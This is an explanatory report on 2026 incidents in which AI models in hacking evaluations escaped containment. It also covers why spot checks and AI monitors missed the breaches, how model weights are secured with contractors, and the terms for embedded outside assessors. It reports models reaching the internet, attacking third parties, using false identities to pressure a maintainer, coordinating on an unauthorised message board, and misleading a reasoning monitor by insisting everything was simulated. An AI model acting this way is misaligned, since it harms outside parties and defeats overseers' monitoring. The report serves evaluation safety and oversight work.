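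Nobody checked the network paths before the tests began. This was a failure of reviewing and accepting, because a developer should accept a test environment before accepting its results. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the test machine had a direct internet connection, so an engineer could have found the fault by trying to open a public web page. That check might have missed the route Mythos 5 used, which depended on credentials left inside the exercise. To find that route, a reviewer would have had to know what each credential gave access to.

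Live monitoring is part of supervising, and neither company had a monitor that caught the breaches as they happened. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published its package at about its 1,400th, after a long search for an email provider and a phone number to register an account with. A supervisor would have had more than 1,300 actions to stop it.

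The late transcript review was another failure of reviewing and accepting, this time of the evaluation results. Anthropic found the earliest of its first three cases about three months after it happened, and the January case about seven months after. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

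Anthropic also accepts that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and needed a process for verifying that a sealed environment was really sealed. Establishing such a process is part of setting standards. In the spring, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that outside firms ran. It therefore had people who could have checked Irregular's network, but had not recognised that it needed them there.

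Irregular missed the same faults and had more direct control of the machines, but Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. This matches the nuclear regulator's rule that an operator stays accountable for its contractors' work. If developers want contractors to check the network before every test, they also have to allow time for it in a schedule of two or three days.

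### Why a spot check would probably have missed the breaches

A developer could read a random sample of transcripts, as it would regrade a sample of labels. If it samples n of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs is approximately

1 − (1 − n / 141,006)⁶

With 1,000 transcripts, the chance is about 4 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need about 39 per cent of all runs, or 55,400 transcripts. One person reading them at one hour each would need about 1,500 working weeks.

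Those figures assume that the reader recognises every breach they see. That is hard in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to attack things and a real company may be described in the transcript as part of the exercise. If readers recognised 60 per cent of breaches, the developer would need to sample about 66 per cent of the runs for the same 95 per cent chance.

Finding one affected run also doesn't reveal the other incidents. Four of the six affected runs involved the same company, and the other two incidents each happened in a single run. A 39 per cent sample would have had about a 13 per cent chance of including a run from each of the three incidents. To find them all, the developer would have to treat the first incident it found as a reason to search every run, as Anthropic did.

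Spot checks are a reasonable way to look for common faults in the setup but a poor way to look for rare attacks, because rarer problems require larger samples. An open connection is present whether or not the model uses it, so it can be far more common than a breach. If one run in 100 had an open connection, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such run. Testing the network in every environment would be better still, because an environment may serve thousands of runs.

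### What AI reviewers found and missed

Reading every transcript is possible only with AI. Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent to search the records and found three incidents within two days, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and found the January breach in the missed transcripts. An AI reviewer can't report a breach in a file it wasn't given, so a developer needs a separate list of all its runs to confirm that the search is complete.

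Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would find all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. It could test the search better by planting realistic breaches of other kinds.

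False alarms are also a problem. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs, people would have to check about 1,410 harmless transcripts to find the six that mattered. Irregular says existing monitors flag most of the legitimate attacks in its exercises. Anthropic found the same with the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. These filters would have blocked the three main incidents, but they react to the exercise's opening instructions, so they would also block a safe test.

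The most worrying error involved a monitor that read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested it on the old transcripts, it caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's staff had also trusted the models' statements too much. In July they wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's training, partly because the models had described the internet as a simulation. In September they withdrew this, saying they should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

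One of their experiments suggests that a reviewer, whether a person or an AI, should examine the network records before reading the model's explanation of them. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the original run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

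People still have to check the AI reviewers, and those people also make mistakes. Anthropic says that it couldn't verify every classification by hand and that some of its AI graders may be badly designed or calibrated. It trusts comparisons between experimental conditions more than any single percentage. In separate checks on training environments, its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct AI warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A developer should therefore record why reviewers dismiss warnings and have a second person check some of the dismissals.

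### Two tests with different owners

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July 2026, in tests that it designed and ran itself. It gave seven models a hacking challenge in simulated networks, with internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

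In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The model also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and reused some of its accounts and files. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

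AISI found no resulting harm, but it had not been watching the runs as they happened. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. A spot check would have been much more likely to find an affected run here than in Anthropic's records, because a random sample of 20 of the 122 transcripts would have had about an 85 per cent chance of including one.

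AISI understood hacking and containment and had published guidelines on building secure test environments. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI's mistakes were in specifying and supervising, and no contractor was involved in either.

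OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began in an environment that OpenAI ran itself. The test, ExploitGym, gave models no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal server running Artifactory. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, moved to a machine with internet access, and took evaluation answers from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and began to contain it before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

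The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the breach with METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also got into an account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

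OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its technical report says that agents had used Artifactory to communicate with each other in May, then compromised it in early July and caused an outage. A security tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI owned the environment and its records and employed people who could understand them, but it did not act on these signs in time. It was more like NASA before the loss of Columbia than like a customer who lacked expertise.

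| | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | AISI's test | OpenAI's ExploitGym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the environment | A contractor | A government body | The developer |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Closed, but models broke through |
| Known extent | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs | About 700 agents |
| What exposed it | Anthropic's search of old transcripts | General security monitoring | Hugging Face's own security team |

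### Whether in-house testing would have prevented the breaches

Building the tests itself would have prevented Anthropic's misunderstanding with a supplier, but two teams in the same company can also disagree about a network setting, and an employee can invent a company name that turns out to be real. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a breach of outside systems. This is the closest available comparison between in-house and outside tests at one developer, but Anthropic hasn't published the number of runs or misconfigurations in each group.

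METR (2026), an outside evaluator, said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no sign of agents hacking third parties. There are too few cases, and the tests differ too much, to tell whether contractors' environments are more or less secure than developers' own.

Because four developers used the same supplier, one faulty setup led to breaches at all four. The supplier could also pass on a warning quickly, as it did to OpenAI two days after Anthropic's message. Separate in-house environments would have limited each fault to one developer, but a developer that found a dangerous mistake in its own network would have had less reason to tell its competitors.

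A developer could have prevented the Irregular breaches without taking over the work or having a team capable of designing every exercise. It needed someone with the skill to test the network and the authority to delay the evaluation until the network was sealed, as well as a monitor connected to a person or program that could stop a run. Keeping the work in house did not prevent OpenAI's breach. An ordinary check of the settings would not have revealed an unknown flaw, but staff could have investigated the message board and the outage before starting tens of thousands more agents.

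### What Anthropic and the others changed

After the breaches, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the old incidents, but it built them knowing what had happened, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of escape.

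It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation;
- have the model under test try to escape from the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models that face an impossible task tend to look for other routes;
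- state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("you have no internet access");
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop any run that exceeds its limits.

These practices cover most of what went wrong at Irregular, and Anthropic resumed outside tests once they were in place. However, the evaluator does the checking, so Anthropic could again depend on a wrong assurance unless its own staff see the results of the escape test or repeat part of it.

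Clear instructions won't be enough either. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript and inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A prompt at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore lose much of its effect. Newer models behave better, but not reliably. In a simulated exercise designed to provoke them, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5.

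OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its outside testing in the following weeks. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for monitoring, stopping a test, and reporting incidents. Fortune reports that OpenAI has increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use in its own tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the company also shut down and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

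Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, expanded human review, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It now plans to recheck fictional names before each run because someone can register a matching domain after the first check. It also promised a white paper on secure testing in August, which was still a plan when it published its account of the incidents.

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September with an initial term of eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, so the investigation could run into November or beyond. A separate METR review published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section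 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and did not investigate the breaches.

Three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October. The agencies tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By that definition, a developer should investigate an open connection even if no model has used it.

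### Records and rights for the next contract

Participants in a NIST workshop in May had already asked for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A column in SC Media proposes three contract terms for buyers of AI security tests. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its network access, the targets, and the safeguards in force. The evaluator would also notify every customer whose tests had passed through a faulty environment, even if it found the fault during another customer's test. Finally, customers could require the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

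With such records, Irregular could have answered the main question on 27 July by looking up which runs had used the open network. Anthropic might not have overlooked a set of transcripts, and Irregular's other customers would not have had to wonder whether only one setting was faulty. The notice would also have reached clients too small to have a research team search old transcripts. ComplexDiscovery notes that the developers' contracts with their evaluators aren't public, so some of these terms may already have been in force.

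The record has to show the network access that the evaluator measured at the time of the run. A record copied from the specification would have been useless here, because Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access, and the record would have repeated that mistaken belief for every affected run.

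## Security records: infrastructure and contractors' access to models and data

In Irregular's tests, models got out of a contractor's network. Developers also have to keep intruders out of the networks where they train and store their models, and other companies own many of those networks. The most valuable thing on these networks is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and train it to ignore its safeguards.

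### Who controls what on a rented machine

Cloud companies call the division of work between themselves and their customers a "shared responsibility model". CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI work, publishes a list of who looks after each layer. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sets out the legal side in its standard customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026. Two American security agencies cover encryption keys in NSA and CISA's *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024). Together they give roughly this picture:

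| Layer | Host | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Runs them | Has no role |
| Chips, servers and the network between them | Monitors, repairs and replaces them | Makes sure its jobs survive a failed machine |
| Operating system and drivers | Supplies and maintains them | Chooses the version, until the host retires it |
| Encryption keys | Holds them or offers a key service | Chooses the arrangement and decides who may use them |
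| User accounts | Sets the outer limits | Decides who can do what |
| Weights and data | Provides the storage | Protects and backs up what is in it |
| Logs | Watches the health of its hardware | Collects and reads the records of its own accounts and programs |

Under the AWS agreement, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its contractors do, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. If someone stole a developer's weights, the developer could recover little from AWS, because the agreement excludes claims for the value of the customer's content and generally limits damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A large AI developer probably negotiates better terms, but compensation would not restore its exclusive control of the weights.

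AWS also promises not to look at a customer's content except to run the service or obey the law, and CoreWeave makes a similar promise. But CoreWeave supplies the operating system and runs the software that assigns jobs to machines, so its administrators may be able to access more than they are allowed to. A developer can't easily check whether the administrators keep the promise, which makes this part of the service a credence good.

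Many gaps are simpler. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that customers often assume the host is securing something they are supposed to secure themselves. For example, a developer might copy its weights to a CoreWeave storage volume and expect CoreWeave to control who reads them, when CoreWeave provides only the volume.

### A draft standard for protecting weights

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a report for the research organisation RAND that defined five levels of security for model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into detailed requirements. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, who may spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The standard is a first draft, so it shows what security specialists think is necessary, not what any developer does. Security executives from Anthropic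 and OpenAI contributed to it, as did Irregular's chief technology officer.

The draft puts the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building where only tested and signed programs can run. Hardware limits how much data can leave. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy the model, or about three by compressing it to a quarter of its size. The same connection could carry about 250 four-kilobyte answers per second. The limit protects the weights even if nobody notices the theft at first, but whoever sets it must know the model's size, how far a thief could compress the model, and how much output the developer needs.

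Under the draft, any operation on the weights needs the approval of two people, at least one of them a "custodian" with the highest of five levels of clearance. Vendors may enter the protected area only if a custodian escorts them, and someone must log what they do. A host's technicians normally replace broken chips in a building the customer never visits, so a developer that followed the draft would have to either station its own custodians at the host's data centre or put the host's technicians through the same vetting.

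The draft also recommends that the developer test a sample of chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that the host computer can't read the chip's memory, that the chip rejects unsigned software, and that it can prove its identity and settings with a cryptographic signature. Engineers who can run these tests are rare, and the developer needs them early because a manufacturer can't add these features once it has finished the design.

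### Deciding who gets access

A developer can buy access controls, such as login systems and background checks, and specialist hosts are probably better at keeping intruders out than an AI company would be. But deciding who needs access requires knowledge of the work. A physician who grades medical answers needs to see the answers, but not the weights or the next model's training plan. An evaluation firm may need a model with its safeguards turned off, but it can usually send questions to a copy that stays on the developer's servers.

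Thiergart and colleagues want the developer to assign one of the five clearance levels to every post and review it each year. They extend the levels to some suppliers' staff, much as ONR lets selected embedded contractors count towards an operator's capability. They doubt that private background checks are good enough against foreign intelligence services, and suggest that developers may need a government's help. A developer may therefore be unable to vet people well enough, whether it does the work itself or hires a contractor.

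People also tend to keep access they no longer need after they change jobs or their contracts end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team at Google DeepMind that continuously supervises who can access each part of the model infrastructure and how they use that access. The team looks for suspicious behaviour and for permissions it can remove. A contractor could list the permissions, but it would have to ask the developer's managers which ones people still need.

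### Holding the keys

A thief can't use encrypted weights without the key. NSA and CISA describe several ways to manage keys. The host can create and manage them itself, or offer a key service in which the customer chooses the keys and the rules for their use. The customer can rent a dedicated hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. The customer can also keep the keys in its own system or with a second company, so that the host can't manage them.

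None of these fully protects a running model, because the chip must work on decrypted weights. "Confidential computing" is meant to solve this by isolating part of the computer's memory from the host. Thiergart and colleagues point out that isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that vendors don't claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about highly capable attackers and proposes a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing. Until such a device exists, a developer that holds its own keys still has to trust whoever guards the building.

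NSA and CISA warn that a dedicated module can be a risk if the customer lacks the resources to manage it. A developer that deletes the wrong key loses everything encrypted with it, including evidence it may need after a break-in. A small developer might do better with its host's key service, provided it sets the rules itself. Under every arrangement, NSA and CISA leave the customer to define who has which role. They also recommend regular audits of where, how and by whom the keys are used. To audit that use, the developer must know where every copy of its weights is and which programs have a reason to decrypt them.

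### Reading the logs

Suppose 2,000 employees and contractors each open 200 files or programs a day on the developer's systems, creating 400,000 records. If software flags one in a thousand as unusual, people have 400 alerts to read. At ten minutes each, that takes about 67 hours a day, which requires nine people working eight-hour shifts. A security firm can supply those people around the clock, and it knows how intruders behave because it sees them at other clients.

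An outside security firm knows less than the developer about what the developer's staff normally do. A researcher who copies several terabytes at three in the morning may be stealing a model, or moving a training run to another data centre before a deadline. An outside analyst would have to ask someone at the developer which it was. The developer therefore needs at least a few people who understand both the logs and the research, and who can open an investigation of a colleague. It could measure the firm's work as it would a labelling firm's, by staging a few harmless thefts and counting how many the firm reports.

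The developer must also be able to read the logs. When a contractor signs in to its own systems to reach a model, part of the record stays on those systems, and the developer can't read that part unless the contract gives it access.

### Commanding the response to an incident

The host can isolate a machine in minutes and knows which other customers have the same problem. Forensic firms can reconstruct an intrusion better than most developers. But someone has to decide whether to take a model offline, which credentials to cancel, whether to keep a compromised machine running to learn more, and whom to tell. Whoever decides must weigh the harm from the attack against the harm from stopping a service that hospitals or businesses may be using. A hired incident commander could recommend a decision, but the developer would be responsible for it.

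Thiergart and colleagues want the insider-threat team to include legal, human resources and physical security staff, because the intruder may be an employee. A contractor has no authority to suspend the developer's employee, and sometimes the suspect will be the contractor's own worker.

AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the account poses a security risk to others. If a model used the developer's rented machines to attack a third party, a suspension could cut the developer off from the logs and tools it needed to investigate, unless it kept copies elsewhere.

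### Three contractor breaches

#### Mixpanel, November 2025

Mixpanel recorded how people used the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. An attacker got into its systems through a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), and exported a file of customer data. The file included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the file contained no conversations, passwords or payment details.

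Mixpanel itself discovered the intrusion on 8 or 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data with OpenAI until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day. It stopped using Mixpanel, began notifying users, and started wider security reviews of its other vendors. On 19 December it added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users.

OpenAI waited about 16 days for the exported file, which it needed to establish exactly whose data the attacker had taken. A contract could require faster delivery. OpenAI could also have reduced the harm by deciding, when it ordered the service, not to send visitors' names and email addresses to the supplier, since counting visits to a web page doesn't require them.

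#### Mercor, spring 2026

Attackers put malicious code into a version of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. Mercor, the data company that employed Katya, was one of many victims. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the incident led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people and that developers' training methods may also have leaked.

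Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. According to a Benzinga report based partly on WIRED's coverage, OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether its datasets had leaked, and said the breach had not affected its users' data.

A developer can't undo what a rival learns from its grading criteria the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that knowledge of how to improve a model, unlike the model's weights, is spread across documents, messages and people, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Labelling firms necessarily hold some of this knowledge. The only reliable protection is to tell each firm less, but labellers grade less well when they don't know the purpose of their work.

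#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Members of a private online forum got access the same day. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report of 21 April). Tom's Hardware adds that the group allegedly used ordinary internet research tools and succeeded partly because of information from an earlier data breach.

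Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said the group had used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for hacking. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no sign that its own systems were affected. It did not confirm the details of how the group had reportedly gained access.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the first login used valid credentials, so a password check alone would not have stopped it. Later checks had a better chance of stopping the group. Anthropic could have required a registered device for each login, and comparing the contractor's logins with its staff list might have revealed outsiders. The group wanted the restricted model, so the failure could be serious even if, as Anthropic stated, its own systems were unaffected.

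#### What went unreported

These three cases can't show how often contractors lose data, because nobody can count the breaches that companies kept quiet or never noticed. Disclosure laws mostly cover breaches of personal data. Mixpanel and Mercor both held such data, whereas the Mythos access became public because someone talked to a reporter. A contractor that lost only a developer's test questions might tell the developer and nobody else. The cases also don't show that developers' own staff would have been more careful, since there is no comparable record of breaches that began with employees.

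### When rivals share a supplier

Mercor's customers included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so one compromised software library put three competitors' secrets at risk. Irregular's faulty test environment had a similar effect. A developer can divide its work among several suppliers, but this reduces some risks and increases others.

Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a year. A developer that gives all its grading criteria to one firm has a 5 per cent chance of losing all of them. If it gives a quarter to each of four firms, and their breaches are unrelated, the chance of losing at least some rises to about 19 per cent, but the chance of losing everything almost disappears. The average loss is the same either way. Dividing the criteria is worthwhile if a rival could do little with a quarter of them.

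A developer can't divide access to a restricted model in this way. If one evaluation firm can use the whole model, the chance that an outsider gets in through that firm is 5 per cent. With four such firms, the chance that an outsider gets in through one of them is 19 per cent. A developer that still wants several firms' opinions could let them test in turn and close each firm's account when its work ends.

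The calculation also assumes that the suppliers fail separately, but four labelling firms might all use LiteLLM or all rent from AWS. Thiergart and colleagues therefore recommend an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, checks on the suppliers' own suppliers, and security terms that bind subcontractors. For the strongest protection of a connection between buildings, they require two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

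A single customer may struggle to get such terms from a large supplier. In March 2026, the NSA and allied agencies issued guidance with examples of terms to ask for, including audit rights, separate cloud storage, limits on the use of customer data, and requirements for continuity of service, according to TechInformed. Rivals that share a supplier could request one audit together and split the cost, as banks do, but each would have to keep its own data out of it.

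### What an exit plan needs

A developer may have to leave a supplier after a breach, a bankruptcy or a change of owner, as Scale AI's customers did. The standard AWS agreement shows how little time a host may give:

| Event | Time the customer gets |
|---|---|
| AWS discontinues an important function | At least 12 months' notice, with exceptions for emergencies and legal problems |
| AWS ends the contract without giving a cause | At least 30 days' notice, then 30 days to retrieve data if it has paid its bills |
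| AWS ends the contract for cause | 30 days to correct most breaches, but none in some cases, and no promised period to retrieve data |
| AWS suspends an account as a security risk | None |

AWS can also transfer the agreement to a company that buys AWS, without the customer's consent. A developer worried that a rival might buy its host would need to negotiate a right to leave.

Sixty days may not be enough for a developer to move its data. Moving ten petabytes of training data and old models would take about 93 days over a connection of ten gigabits per second, or about nine days over one ten times faster. The developer should therefore already have a second copy of whatever it can't recreate, stored in another company's building and encrypted with keys that the first host doesn't hold. It also needs to check what happens to the copy it leaves behind. NSA and CISA note that cloud companies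 often erase data by destroying the encryption key, and frequently guarantee the key's destruction only after several months.

Computing capacity is harder to replace than data labelling. Labelling customers could move to Scale's competitors within weeks, but a developer that loses tens of thousands of chips may find that other hosts have already rented out their own chips. Engineers may also have to adapt software that depends on the first host's storage and job scheduler. The plan should state which services the developer would keep running on the remaining machines. Safety monitoring should be among the first services to move, because a model that keeps answering users without it is more dangerous than one that is offline.

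For a data or evaluation contractor, the plan must ensure that the developer has its guidelines, test code and past results in its own storage, a list of every account the contractor can use, and someone who can close all those accounts the same day. Closing them could stop an evaluation halfway through, so that person must know which release depends on that evaluation.

The developer can test much of this at low cost by restoring a small model from the second copy on another host twice a year, using staff who didn't write the instructions. If they have to call the first host for help, the developer learns what knowledge it still needs to bring in house.

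## Contracts and law: judgements that outsiders should make

A developer with expert staff, good records and a tested exit plan can still give a biased answer when asked whether its model is safe, because it earns money by releasing the model and loses money by delaying it. The public also can't see most of the evidence, however expert the developer's staff are, so it has to trust whoever judges that evidence.

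### How an interest affects a judgement

A developer can favour itself without lying. In the earlier example of the biology test, the score fell below the developer's threshold if its staff dropped the broken tasks, but above it if they assumed that the model would have solved them. The staff could defend either choice, but only the first would let the developer release the model without extra safeguards.

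Suppose a model is dangerous, and each reasonable scoring method has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly putting it below the threshold. If the developer tries three methods and reports the lowest score, the chance of a false "safe" result rises to about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³) if the methods err independently. Methods applied to the same records will share some errors, so the real figure would be between 20 and 49 per cent. Choosing one method before anyone sees the results keeps the chance at 20 per cent. The developer's own staff could make that choice, but outsiders would have to trust that they made it before seeing the results.

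The same interest may affect whether a developer blames an accident on a faulty setup or on the model's training. Anthropic revised its first account of the cyber incidents on this point.

An outsider is therefore better placed to judge whether the evidence supports a public safety claim, how serious an incident was, whether the developer kept its published commitments, and whether it had good reason to withhold evidence. The developer should still decide whether to release the model, because it has to answer for the consequences.

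### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the incidents in Irregular's tests, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for embedded assessors, people employed by an independent assessor who work inside a developer's offices and systems. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*, Amodei wanted assessors to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI supported "editorial independence".

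Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators, published an open letter with five conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that:

1. assessors control what they write, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings;
2. developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree;
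3. assessors publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board;
4. developers do not retaliate against assessors for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues in such cases;
5. assessors get the access that senior employees doing similar risk assessments have, including private conversations with staff.

More than 200 people have signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that developers may choose as assessors, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and would benefit from the conditions on access and funding. Those conditions therefore deserve close scrutiny, but such organisations would lose business under the conditions on conflicts of interest.

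Two people told Reuters that in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. The developers feared that assessors would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring assessors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

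The fear of leaks is reasonable. Much of what an assessor needs to see, such as how a developer trains its models, is what a competitor would most like to know. Assessors can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But a rule against working at two developers would make assessors harder to find, because few organisations can do this work and METR now does it at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

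### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access.

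SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. For now, Anthropic can block publication of an unwelcome finding, so in this respect SecureBio is closer to a contractor than an independent assessor.

Anthropic expects an assessor of its most advanced models to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). This expertise includes being able to notice when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to be well behaved. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose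 its examiners or end their stay.

### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces these terms.

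| | Evaluators' minimum conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | Same as senior staff who assess risk | Roughly the same as the risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Candid and one to one | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
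| What stays closed | Sensitive data of customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redaction | Narrow grounds and a time limit | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
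| Publication | Assessor has full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |

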